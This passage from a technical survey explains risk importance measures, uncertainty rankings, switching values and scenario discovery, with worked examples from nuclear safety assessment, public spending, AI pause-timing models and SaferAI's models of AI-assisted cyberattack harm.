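Most programs also add up the cut sets' probabilities and ignore overlaps, which overstates the risk when probabilities are high. Epstein and Rauzy give the example of a system that fails if any three of its six components fail, where each component has a 0.1 probability of failing. Adding the probabilities of the 20 cut sets gives 0.02, but the exact probability of system failure is 0.01585. If the top event could also result from a separate cause with a probability of 0.018, the approximation would wrongly rank the system above that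 cause.

Such errors affected much of the plant model that Epstein and Rauzy solved with both cut sets and binary decision diagrams in *Can we trust PRA?* (2005). Epstein later presented the comparison to an ACRS subcommittee. According to the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007), the model covered 181 accident sequences that could follow a loss of outside power at a Japanese plant. Compared with the diagrams, the cut-set method underestimated 53 sequences, overestimated the other 128, and ranked the full set in a different order.

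Some subcommittee members were not convinced that this mattered. John Stetkar asked whether the largest errors affected only very rare sequences, and Epstein couldn't remember. George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, said nobody would care if the exact answer was 3.2 in 100,000 and a program found 3. Epstein reported that in another model the errors had cancelled out and both methods gave nearly the same core damage frequency, although he called this fortuitous.

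These answers give better reasons to trust the total than to trust the ranking. In the model where the totals agreed, the accident sequences still came out in a different order. Epstein also described a study by Duflot, based on a French reference plant, in which the values and order of the importance measures changed with each truncation level, even when the level was adequate for estimating core damage frequency. However, Epstein and Rauzy found that component rankings in the Japanese model were less affected than the sequence frequencies, and they cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from one test case.

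Bäckström and colleagues recommend replacing FV with fractional contribution, the share of risk that would disappear without the event. They recommend calculating it with a decision diagram built from the list of cut sets, which corrects for overlaps but can't restore the cut sets that truncation removed. Epstein criticised a similar proposal because an exact calculation on a shortened list always gives a lower total than the other available methods. The usual approximation overstates the risk from the remaining cut sets, which partly makes up for the missing ones.

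Analysts also tend to calculate importance from the mean of each uncertain probability. In the fault-tree example, suppose C's probability is equally likely to be 0.0001 or 0.0019. Its mean is 0.001, which gives A an FV of 0.67. But A's FV is 0.95 at the lower value and 0.51 at the higher, an average of 0.73. The ACRS considered using the means reasonable unless the uncertainties are very large.

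### Arbitrary cut-offs and temporary ranks

RAW does not reflect how likely a failure is. In the water line that Laitonen and Niemelä analysed, the pipe and the pump both start with a RAW of 99, although the pump accounts for 99% of the risk. Using FV alongside RAW separates the pump from the pipe, but the analyst then has to choose a cut-off for each measure.

Plants made this choice in different ways. In one scheme from the committee's February 2000 letter, an FV above 0.1 or a RAW above 100 was enough to give a component high significance, even if it didn't meet the paired cut-offs of 0.005 and 2. Other applications used different numbers, and some plants gave one measure more weight than the other.

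The same cut-off also allows different amounts of risk at different plants. An FV of 0.005 represents a yearly core damage frequency of 5 in 10 million at a plant where the total is 1 in 10,000, but only 5 in a billion at a plant where the total is 1 in a million. The ACRS quoted Cheok and colleagues' conclusion that "it does not make much sense to define a universal criterion based on RAW". They also objected to a fixed cut-off for FV if the aim is to control absolute changes in risk.

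The risk of misreading the measures was already known. In 1996 K. N. Fleming had presented *Developing Useful Insights and Avoiding Misleading Conclusions from Risk Importance Measures in PSA Applications*, which the committee cited. Vesely, who had helped introduce RAW, replied to Cheok and colleagues in 1998 with *Supplemental Viewpoints on the Use of Importance Measures in Risk-Informed Regulatory Applications*, and they published a one-page response.

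Laitonen and Niemelä dispute one claim from this exchange, that FV and RAW have no direct relation. If a component's failure probability is known, either measure can be calculated from the other using the identity between them. The claim is true only across components with different failure probabilities. An FV of 0.01 corresponds to a RAW of 1.09 if the component fails one time in ten, and to a RAW of 11 if it fails one time in 1,000.

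Even a correct ranking may change once a component is improved. In the fault-tree example, A and B each start with an FV of 0.67 and C with 0.33. Halving A's probability makes all three equal at 0.5. Halving it again lowers A and B to 0.33 and raises C to 0.67, so a manager who kept following the original ranking would be working on the wrong component.

An improvement can even move a component into a higher significance category. Laitonen and Niemelä added a second pump and valve to their water line and made the pipe more reliable. They then made the second pump ten times more reliable, which moved it from medium to high significance with cut-offs of 0.1 for FV and 1,000 for RAW. Its valve, which they hadn't altered, moved from low to high. The valve stays in the same place on the plot they prefer, which shows Birnbaum importance against failure probability.

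Adding redundancy may not change a component's FV or RAW. If the plant in the committee's 1999 example installs a second protection system that also fails one time in 100, core damage frequency falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The first system still has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 100, because the risk with and without it has fallen by the same factor. Its Birnbaum importance, however, falls a hundredfold. RAW does change when part of the risk comes from elsewhere, which is why a backup for C lowers C's RAW in the fault-tree example.

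In its 1999 letter, the committee said it did not want plants to abandon importance measures. Defenders of the measures mainly argue that an expert panel makes the final classification, using the scores along with other information about the plant. The committee accepted this but wanted panels to know the method's limits. It advised giving them sensitivity analyses, results from alternative approaches, and an evaluation of what those results mean for core damage frequency and large early release frequency. It also called for formal training and a project to identify the limitations of each approach.

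A panel that knows the model omits earthquakes can allow for them, but it may have no reason to question a RAW of 1 that results from truncation. The later section 50.69 procedure addresses the group problem more directly by modeling all the low-rated components as less reliable at once and checking total risk.

### Top Event Prevention Analysis

Some plants told the committee that they didn't use importance measures. Instead of scoring components one by one, they used Top Event Prevention Analysis to find a combination of equipment that would prevent the accident if it worked. Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, proposed this method as an alternative because importance measures are hard to interpret when classifying components.

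The analyst starts with the minimal cut sets and chooses a level of protection. At level one, the protected equipment must include at least one member of every cut set. At level two, it must include at least two members of each, or the only member if a set has just one. A computer finds the smallest combinations of equipment that meet the chosen level, and plant staff can choose among them by cost or convenience.

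In the fault-tree example, the cut sets are A with B, and C alone. At level one, the plant must protect C and either A or B. At level two, it must protect all three. C belongs to every solution, although it ranks last on FV. In the example with two redundant pumps, the method would not let the plant relax the controls on both, because their joint failure is a cut set and at least one pump needs protection. According to the February 2000 letter, the method may have desirable defence-in-depth characteristics.

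Neither adding earthquakes to the fault-tree example, which would add a cut set, nor using an overcautious probability would weaken the case for protecting A, B or C. The probability wouldn't matter because the selection depends on which events appear together. But the method can't protect against a cut set that the analyst omitted or the software discarded.

The choice among solutions can also greatly affect risk. If the plant protects A and C, and B deteriorates until it always fails, the probability of the top event rises to 0.101. If it protects B and C instead, and A always fails, the probability rises only to 0.021. Both solutions meet the level-one condition, so the analyst still has to calculate total risk before choosing.

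The method is still used to select equipment. *Development of a Risk-Informed IST Program at Palisades Using Top Event Prevention* describes its use at the Palisades nuclear plant to review which equipment belongs in the testing programme. More recently, Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, applied it to cybersecurity at nuclear plants, where one use is to find the smallest set of digital devices worth protecting from attack.

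## Importance to risk versus importance to uncertainty

The nuclear rankings described so far measure how much an event contributes to the estimated risk, regardless of how well its probability is known. A poorly understood event can produce most of the uncertainty in the estimate while adding little to the expected risk. A plant manager deciding what to repair may therefore need a different ranking of the same events than a research director deciding what to study.

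### The fault-tree example with uncertain probabilities

Suppose each probability in the fault-tree example (A and B together, or C alone) is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution whose mean is the value used so far. Nuclear analysts usually describe the spread of such a distribution by its error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median.

| Event | Mean | Error factor | Median | 95th percentile |
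|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | 0.080 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.02 | 10 | 0.0075 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0024 |

To find the variance shares, start by converting each error factor to a log standard deviation. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so

σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

This gives 0.67 for A and C and 1.40 for B. As in the product model, the variance divided by the square of the mean is e^(σ²) − 1, or 0.56 for A and C and 6.10 for B. The risk is the product of A and B plus C, and the means of those two terms are 0.002 and 0.001. If the three uncertainties are independent, the variance splits as follows:

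| Piece | Calculation | Variance (millionths) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.002² × 0.56 | 2.2 | 5.5% |
| B alone | 0.002² × 6.10 | 24.4 | 60% |
| A and B interacting | 0.002² × 0.56 × 6.10 | 13.7 | 34% |
| C | 0.001² × 0.56 | 0.6 | 1.4% |
| Total | | 40.9 | 100% |

The standard deviation of the risk is 0.0064, more than twice the mean of 0.003. (The lognormal for B exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability, about once in 4,000 draws. Capping A and B at 1 lowers the standard deviation by about a tenth but moves each share by only about one percentage point.)

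| Event | Fussell–Vesely (FV) | Risk achievement worth (RAW) | First-order share | Total-order share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 7 | 5.5% | 39% |
| B | 0.67 | 34 | 60% | 93% |
| C | 0.33 | 334 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

A and B tie on FV, but learning B's true probability would remove about eleven times as much variance as learning A's. C ranks first on RAW but hardly affects the spread. Once B's probability is known, A accounts for almost all of the average remaining variance, so an analyst trying to narrow the estimate would study B, then A, and probably never C.

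If the analyst knew that A's probability was exactly 0.1, its variance share would fall to zero, but its FV would still be 0.67. The opposite would happen if the model also included a suspected design flaw that has a 0.1% chance of being real and, if real, causes the top event with a probability of 0.3. The flaw would add only 0.0003 to the expected risk, or 9% of the new total, but would account for 69% of the variance.

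### Iman and Hora's measures

Reliability analysts developed separate measures for uncertainty during the 1980s. Bier proposed one in an MIT doctoral thesis, *A measure of uncertainty importance for components in fault trees*. In *Sensitivity analysis approach for robust probabilistic risk assessment*, Ahmed (1986) ranked components by their effect on both the mean and the variance of the top event's probability.

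Iman and Hora (1990), in *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance for Use in Fault Tree System*, compared three measures, two of them new. The first is the expected reduction in the variance of the top event's frequency if the analyst resolved the uncertainty about one event. Dividing this reduction by the total variance gives the first-order share in the table above. The second measure applies the same calculation to the logarithm of the frequency, and the third uses shifts in the quantiles of the frequency's distribution. They found that each measure has advantages and disadvantages.

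The log version changes the ranking in the fault-tree example. B still ranks first with about 61% of the log variance, but C rises to about 18% and overtakes A, which has about 13%. B's distribution is so skewed that its probability is below the mean in about three quarters of draws. As a result, C contributes more to the risk than A and B together in 57% of draws, although its share of the mean risk is only a third. The logarithm gives these ordinary draws more weight relative to the rare draws in which B's probability is very high. The suspected design flaw falls from 69% of the variance to about 3% of the log variance, because it makes no difference in 999 draws out of 1,000.

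Quantile shifts are easier to explain to someone worried about a bad case. The 95th percentile of the risk is about 0.009. It would fall to about 0.0035 if B's probability turned out to be at its median, and rise to about 0.019 if B's probability were at its 95th percentile. If C's probability were at its median or 95th percentile instead, the risk's 95th percentile would be about 0.0085 or 0.010, respectively.

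### Comparing the two rankings in nuclear studies

The Peach Bottom plant's figures in NUREG-1150, the NRC's study of severe accidents, show how far the level of a risk and the uncertainty about it can diverge. The study calculated the plant's earthquake risk twice, once with ground-shaking estimates from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and once with estimates from EPRI. The table gives core damage frequencies per million years of operation, and its last column is the 95th percentile divided by the 5th.

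| Cause | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the plant | 1.9 | 4.5 | 37 |
| Fire | 12 | 20 | 58 |
| Earthquakes, Livermore estimates | 4.4 | 77 | about 5,100 |
| Earthquakes, EPRI estimates | 0.7 | 3.1 | about 570 |

With the Livermore estimates, earthquakes rank first by mean frequency, at about three quarters of the total, but below fire by median frequency. With the EPRI estimates, they have the lowest mean of the three causes but still by far the widest spread. The NRC used the same plant model both times, so the whole difference comes from the ground-shaking estimates. Livermore's team had allowed for wide uncertainty about how shaking weakens with distance, and EPRI's for very little.

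The two kinds of importance are not fully separate, because widening a skewed distribution raises its mean unless the analyst holds the mean fixed, as in the fault-tree example. If the analyst instead kept B's median at 0.0075 and reduced its error factor from 10 to 3, B's mean would fall from 0.02 to 0.0094 and the expected risk from 0.003 to 0.0019. Part of an event's measured importance may therefore come from uncertainty about the event.

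Analysts at Los Alamos and the University of New Mexico calculated both kinds of importance for the K Production Reactor at the Savannah River Site. *Final Report for Subcontract 9-XUO-D1200-1, Task 46* (Haskin, 1995) includes a 1992 master's thesis by Min Huang that extends the measures to groups of events, such as electrical failures and human errors. For each group, the thesis calculates how much the frequency of fuel damage would fall if the events could not happen, and how much the variance of that frequency would fall if the events' probabilities were known. If failure rates based on the same data are equal and the others are independent, the formulas are exact and the analyst doesn't need Monte Carlo sampling.

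Shared failure rates complicate comparison of the two rankings. If a plant has three identical pumps, the analyst normally estimates one failure rate and uses it for all three, so any error in it affects every pump. Borgonovo, Apostolakis and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Importance Measures and Global Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in PSA*, argue that uncertainty analysis must therefore rank parameters, such as the shared failure rate. Standard software, however, calculates importance for basic events, such as the failure of pump 1. To compare the rankings directly, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated FV and the differential importance measure for the parameters of a model of the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho.

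### When the importance measures are themselves uncertain

FV and RAW depend on probabilities, so uncertainty in the probabilities makes them uncertain too. The analyst can get a distribution of scores for each event by drawing a value for every probability, recalculating the measures and repeating this thousands of times. In the fault-tree example, A's FV is 0.67 when calculated from the means, but its median across draws is 0.43, and the middle 90% of its values range from 0.04 to 0.92.

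In *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008), Borgonovo applied this procedure to the Advanced Test Reactor's response to a large leak of coolant. The model had 44 basic events, all with an error factor of 10, and he used 4,096 draws. He set cut-offs of 0.05 for FV and 10 for RAW and counted how often each event fell into each significance category. For eight events, the most frequent category was lower than the point-estimate category. One of them had a point-estimate FV of 0.062 but fell below the 0.05 cut-off in 73% of draws. Skewed distributions probably explain much of this, since a lognormal with an error factor of 10 is below its mean 76% of the time.

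The RAW ranking was more stable than the FV ranking. The events that tied for first on RAW stayed first in every draw, but every event's place in the FV ranking was uncertain. The event with the highest FV had a 46% chance of ranking below the third-ranked event. When Borgonovo ranked the 31 parameters, the errors were in the opposite direction, and seven parameters most often belonged in a higher category than their point estimates indicated.

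Classifying events by a RAW cut-off of 2 is reliable for some events but not others. C's RAW stays above 110 in 95% of draws. A's is 7 when calculated from the means, but it falls below 2 in about 10% of draws. Uncertainty can also move an event above the cut-off. Each of the two redundant pumps in the earlier example has a RAW of 1.5, but if they share one uncertain failure probability, with a mean of 0.01 and an error factor of 10, the RAW exceeds 2 in about 11% of draws. In its guidance, the NRC tells plants to make sure that uncertainty in the data doesn't affect how they categorise equipment, but someone still has to decide how large a chance of misclassification is acceptable.

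Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, propose a single score that accounts for the uncertainty. They divide the expected risk given that the event has happened by the expected risk overall, averaging each over the uncertain probabilities. The score equals ordinary RAW if the uncertainties are independent and the analyst uses mean probabilities as the point estimates. Using mean failure rates is not enough, because the probability of failure is not proportional to the rate. In their example of a system that fails when all three of its components fail, using mean rates changed the system's failure probability from 0.036 to 0.012.

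The independence condition doesn't hold when components share a failure rate. In the pump example, the failure of one pump is evidence that the shared probability is high, so it raises the expected probability for the other from 0.01 to about 0.07. This raises the RAW for a failed pump from below the cut-off to above 4, which is over it. Borgonovo and Smith note that analysts don't usually make this update.

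In a model of a NASA lunar mission, accounting for shared uncertainty changed the risk achievement worth (RAW) ranks of 322 of the 872 basic events, by an average of 13 places. One event's RAW rose from 10.6 to 15.9. The 51 events that could each end the mission alone stayed tied for first place, because the risk becomes 1 if any of them happens. The 479 events with no effect on the risk kept a RAW of 1.

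### Which ranking suits which action

According to Vesely and colleagues, RAW is for protecting a safeguard and risk reduction worth is for improving one. The variance shares have a third use, which is choosing where to gather evidence. In the fault-tree example, RAW supports keeping C rare, risk reduction worth supports looking for an affordable improvement to A or B, and the variance shares support testing B.

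Testing B would show whether the risk is closer to 0.001 or to 0.01, and perhaps whether an upgrade to A or B is worth more than one to C, but it would not in itself make the plant safer. The cost of testing also matters, because a variance share represents the benefit of learning a probability exactly, which no test can achieve. A thousand tests of C would produce about one failure, while a thousand tests of B would produce roughly 8 to 20 if its probability lies between its median and its mean, enough to narrow the estimate considerably.

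A large variance share also doesn't show that learning the input's value would change a decision. Suppose the plant must add a safeguard if the expected risk exceeds 0.02. Even if B's probability were at its 95th percentile, the expected risk would be 0.1 × 0.075 + 0.001 = 0.0085, and the plant would not have to act. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend ranking inputs by information value when the aim is to support a decision. Information value measures how much removing the uncertainty about an input is expected to improve the decision, and it can be expressed in money, such as €5,000 for one input. It is zero if no finding about the input would change the decision, however large the input's share of the variance.

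## Finding the assumptions that change a decision

Threshold analysis identifies the inputs that could change a decision, whatever their share of the variance. The analyst first fixes the decision rule, then solves for the value of an input at which the preferred option changes. Economists call this the input's switching value.

### Solving for the switching value

Suppose a government will pay for new safeguards only if the mean harm in the product model exceeds $10 million a year. The mean is $5.75 million, so it doesn't pay for them. Because the mean is proportional to each input's median, any one median would have to rise by a factor of 10 ÷ 5.75 = 1.74 to change the decision. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1.74, which is 0.55, by an input's log standard deviation shows how large that change is compared with the uncertainty about that input.

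| Input | Median | Switching value | Distance in log standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.001 | 0.00174 | 0.37 |
| Harm per success | $100 million | $174 million | 0.55 |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 17.4 | 1.11 |

A second expert could easily put the median success probability at 0.00174, since the middle 90% of its distribution runs from 0.000085 to 0.012. It would be more surprising if the expert put the median number of attempts at 17.4.

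The table assumes that someone revises an input's median and leaves its spread alone. Learning the input's true value also removes its upper tail, which had been raising the mean. Expected harm would then pass $10 million if the true success probability exceeded 0.0054 (a 13% chance), harm per success exceeded $287 million (15%), or attempts exceeded 19.7 a year (9%). Harm per success now ranks slightly ahead of the success probability, so a published switching value is hard to interpret unless the analyst states what was changed.

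Spreads and correlations have switching values too. With every median unchanged, the mean would rise to $10 million if the log standard deviation of the success probability rose from 1.5 to 1.83, or if the logarithms of the success probability and harm per success had a correlation of 0.37. An analyst who tested only the medians would miss both. Switching values also depend on the decision rule. If the government compared its tolerance with median harm, which is $1 million, an input's median would have to rise tenfold to change the decision.

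When two inputs move together, the decision changes once the product of their multiples reaches 1.74. A success probability 39% higher and harm per success 25% higher would be enough, and each change is just 0.22 log standard deviations. If all three inputs move, 0.18 each is enough. A panel of experts who are all slightly too optimistic could therefore get the decision wrong.

### Switching values in public spending

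In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to appraising spending proposals, makes the method a minimum requirement. Officials should calculate switching values for the preferred option and present them with the shortlist. For example, they might work out how far a cost would have to rise before another shortlisted option became more attractive, or before the preferred option's costs exceeded its benefits.

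The Treasury also suggests switching values for benefits that nobody can price. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and would halve the success probability in the product model. It would avert $2.88 million of expected harm, about $120,000 less than it costs. It would break even if it cut the probability by 52% instead of 50%, or if its unpriced benefits, such as greater public confidence, were worth $120,000 a year. The official then has to use past evidence to explain whether a value that high is likely.

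This works well for one or two inputs, but a model with 33 inputs has 528 pairs and far more combinations of three or four. The analyst rarely knows which ones to test.

### Scenario discovery

In scenario discovery, the analyst runs the model for many possible futures, marks those in which a policy fails, and uses a computer to search for a simple description of what the failures have in common.

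In the product model, the policy could be to add no safeguards, which fails in any future where yearly harm exceeds $10 million. The analyst draws 10,000 futures, sampling each input evenly on a logarithmic scale between its 5th and 95th percentiles. On average, the policy fails in about 1,078 of them.

The usual search algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) explain step by step in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. For each numerical input, it considers cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of the range, then makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. It is called patient because each cut is small. With slices of a tenth, cutting off the lowest success probabilities discards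 no failures and raises the share from 10.8% to 12.0%. Cutting off the lowest numbers of attempts would discard 3% of the failures and raise the share only to 11.6%. PRIM repeats this on the smaller box until few runs remain, and the analyst then picks one box from the sequence.

One candidate contains the futures with a success probability above 0.003 and harm per success above $150 million, whatever the number of attempts. The expected counts are:

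| | Policy fails | Policy holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 784 | 261 | 1,045 |
| Outside the box | 294 | 8,661 | 8,955 |
| Total | 1,078 | 8,922 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, here 784 ÷ 1,078, or 73%. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are failures, here 784 ÷ 1,045, or 75%. Analysts usually judge interpretability, which has no agreed formula, by the number of inputs the box restricts, here two.

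Improving one measure usually worsens another. Adding the condition that attempts exceed 10 a year raises density to 94% but cuts coverage to 46% and gives the reader a third condition to remember. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, argues that no all-purpose formula can settle this trade-off. His software therefore shows the analyst many boxes to choose from.

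No box could describe these failures perfectly, because a box restricts each input separately and the inputs can compensate for one another. Twelve attempts with a success probability of 0.012 and $80 million per success give $11.5 million of harm, which is a failure that lies outside the box. As a remedy, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen mention rotating the data so that the box can restrict combinations of inputs. In the product model, restricting the sum of the three logarithms would capture every failure and nothing else. But that restriction only restates the rule that harm must not exceed $10 million, so a policymaker would learn nothing new from it.

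### Water in California and biofuels in the United States

Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, applied the idea to water management in California. They ran many computer simulations and used statistics on the results to find the cases that mattered most to decision makers' choices. The narrative scenarios came out of this analysis, whereas planners had usually written scenarios first and used them as inputs.

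Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know when the policy would become unacceptably expensive. They varied nine inputs, including the yield of biofuel per ton of plant material and the response of oil supply to prices, in 882 runs chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. The policy failed in 89. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats the search on the original data, with small numerical differences from the published results:

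| Box | Inputs restricted | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last box in the sequence | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Box chosen for closer study | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Same box without the weakest restriction | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The tutorial dropped the weakest restriction, on biofuel production costs, because it wasn't statistically significant. In the final box, the policy tends to become too expensive when the supply of cheap biomass is below 756 million tons (sampled range 450 to 1,000), the backstop price of biomass is above $150 a ton (sampled range $90 to $200), and demand for transport responds weakly to prices. The search found no usable second box for the other 21 failures.

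### Revising the policy

Scenario discovery is one step in robust decision making, in which analysts look for policies that perform acceptably across a wide range of futures instead of best in the most likely one. The analyst starts with a candidate policy, finds the conditions under which it fails, and changes the policy or compares it with alternatives that might do better under those conditions. The analyst then tests the revised policy the same way. In the biofuel case, a revision might relax the 25% target automatically whenever the price of biomass rose above a set level.

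Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen note that scenario exercises struggle when the participants have different interests and worldviews. In scenario discovery, participants only need to see which of their disagreements affect the policy's success, without reconciling their views. Analysts also narrow the list of inputs after running the model, whereas conventional exercises tend to pick a few "megatrends" at the start and may miss a surprising combination.

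### What a box depends on

The sampled ranges affect both the box and its scores. If the analyst had sampled attempts in the product model only between 4.4 and 10 a year, the density of the two-input box would be 56% instead of 75%. A range that left out the dangerous values would hide the failures altogether, so it matters who sets the ranges.

A different sample or algorithm may also give a different box. The EMA Workbench tutorial checked this by repeating the biofuel search on ten resamples of the data. The three inputs in the final box appeared every time. Production cost appeared in nine of the ten, even though its restriction wasn't significant, so reproducibility alone is weak evidence that an input belongs. The tutorial also tried a classification tree, which repeatedly splits the runs into smaller groups. Its best group contained 84 runs, 54 of them failures, and did not restrict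 the biomass supply. Both methods restrict the backstop price and the response of demand, so I trust those two conditions more than the one on biomass supply.

PRIM has particular trouble with inputs that are switches or categories. Removing one setting of a switch can discard half the runs, and the simplest version of the algorithm scores such cuts too highly. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested this on 20,000 runs of a model of European emissions trading with 46 uncertain inputs. Dividing the gain from each cut by the number of runs it removed produced boxes with better coverage and density.

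Everyone also has to agree on what counts as failure. *Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* argues that existing methods need a threshold on a single measure, fixed in advance, and that this is a barrier when decision makers weigh several goals differently. It proposes a version of these methods that handles several outcomes together.

The most common objection is that a box doesn't come with a probability. The policy failed in 10.8% of the sampled futures, but that figure depends on how the analyst sampled them, so it doesn't measure how likely failure is. Under the product model's own distributions, the chance of falling in the two-input box is about 8%. Someone who puts the median success probability at 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would get 0.4%.

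Defenders reply that the method is meant for cases where people dispute the probabilities. Those two people can agree on where the policy fails and argue only about how likely the box is. That helps, but someone still has to judge whether 8% or 0.4% is closer to the truth before paying for protection.

### AI policy models whose advice reverses

A search found no full scenario-discovery study of AI risk, although *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites work on robust decision making. However, several 2026 models show how advice about delaying AI depends on particular assumptions.

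*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a threshold analysis. Its model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below roughly 1%. It also promises that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. The uncertain input is how much protection a month of safety research produces.

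Without safety research, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan fitted to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The two promises leave 30 months. The switching value is therefore 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, of the fitted productivity. Below it, no policy can keep both promises. At half the fitted productivity, the regulator would have to extend the deadline by more than four months or raise the ceiling by about 70%.

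Meeting the 0.57 condition isn't sufficient, because the lab also needs computing power for development. Gan describes a policy that first devotes everything to safety research and then repeats the full-speed development path. The productivity this policy requires is at most 21% above the minimum. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. All these figures depend on the group's judgments, and Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

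In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the length of the takeoff period changes the advice about when a leading developer should pause on its own to do safety research:

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best month to start the pause | 0 | 14.8 |
| Longest pause before the follower overtakes | 12.0 months | 11.9 months |
| Chance of catastrophe with the pause | 29% | 49% |
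| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 80% | 87% |

Doubling the takeoff period changes the best choice from "pause now" to "wait more than a year", but barely changes how long the pause can last. A government unsure about the takeoff period, which is a disputed output of AI timeline models, could plan for a pause of up to a year and leave the start date open. The comparison uses only two takeoff periods, so it doesn't show how long the takeoff must be before starting immediately stops being best. Analysts could use scenario discovery to look for that threshold by sampling the takeoff period together with the rival's speed and the productivity of safety research, and marking the futures in which an immediate pause does worse than a later one.

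The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives different advice because he considers only the interests of people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because superintelligent AI might cure ageing and people will otherwise die. For many settings of his model, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

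His simplest comparison is between launching and never launching. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful launch would give them 1,400, launching gives the longer expected life as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%. If ordinary medicine were expected to extend the 40 years to 700, the switching value would fall to 50%.

A switching value of 97% between launching and never launching doesn't mean that anyone should launch at 97%, because waiting might be better. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Bostrom's advice on waiting depends on the initial risk and the speed of safety progress. When the initial risk is low, he recommends launching as soon as possible, or after a couple of months if safety research is exceptionally fast.

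A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 1% of people die during each year of delay and the survivors all gain equally from a safe launch. If the initial risk is 1%, waiting a year can at best break even, and only if it eliminates the risk entirely. If the initial risk is 20%, waiting a year is better if research during that year brings the risk below 19.2%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today, an assumption that can also reverse the advice. It leaves the aim of minimising existential risk for future work. Someone who also counted future generations would give deaths during a delay much less weight relative to extinction, and could favour waiting a year for a far smaller reduction in risk.

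## What drives estimates of harm from AI misuse

Gan's and Bostrom's models take the danger from AI as an input, while models of AI misuse are meant to estimate it from its causes, such as how many criminals attack and how often they succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) present nine such models of cyberattacks, built by the research organisation SaferAI, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They warn against using the exact numbers for decisions but think the models could help people set priorities, which depends more on what drives the estimates than on the totals.

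### Nine cyberattack models

Each model covers one type of attacker, target and method. At one end, an amateur uses phishing to redirect invoice payments. At the other, a leading state's espionage unit steals weapons designs. All nine models multiply the same four factors:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × success probability × damage per successful attack

This is the product model with the number of attempts split in two. The researchers divided each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as initial access (getting into a network) and execution (running malicious code there). In the model, an attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the success probability is the product of the stage probabilities, each of which assumes success at the stage before.

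The researchers first estimated every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using records of past attacks and expert advice. They then modeled the effect of AI help with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability distribution of each depends on the ones that lead to it. The network's inputs are an AI system's results on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench. If the analyst changes the hardest task that the AI can complete, the distributions of the four factors change, and Monte Carlo sampling gives a new distribution for yearly harm. The increase over the baseline without AI help is called uplift.

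No data link a test score to quantities such as the number of ransomware gangs, so the researchers relied on expert judgment. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to make estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. The scenario had ten uncertain quantities and five tasks from each test, so each expert made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

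For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts. They wrote descriptions of five imaginary specialists and had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each one. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared with those of the nine humans.

### Dividing the uplift among the factors

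Murray and colleagues divide the uplift with the Shapley rule. When a factor joins the group, it switches from its baseline mean to its mean with AI, and the group's value is the logarithm of the resulting harm. Because the factors multiply, switching one of them always adds the same amount to the logarithm, whichever others have already switched. Averaging over all the orders therefore changes nothing, and each factor's Shapley value is just

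ln(mean with AI ÷ baseline mean)

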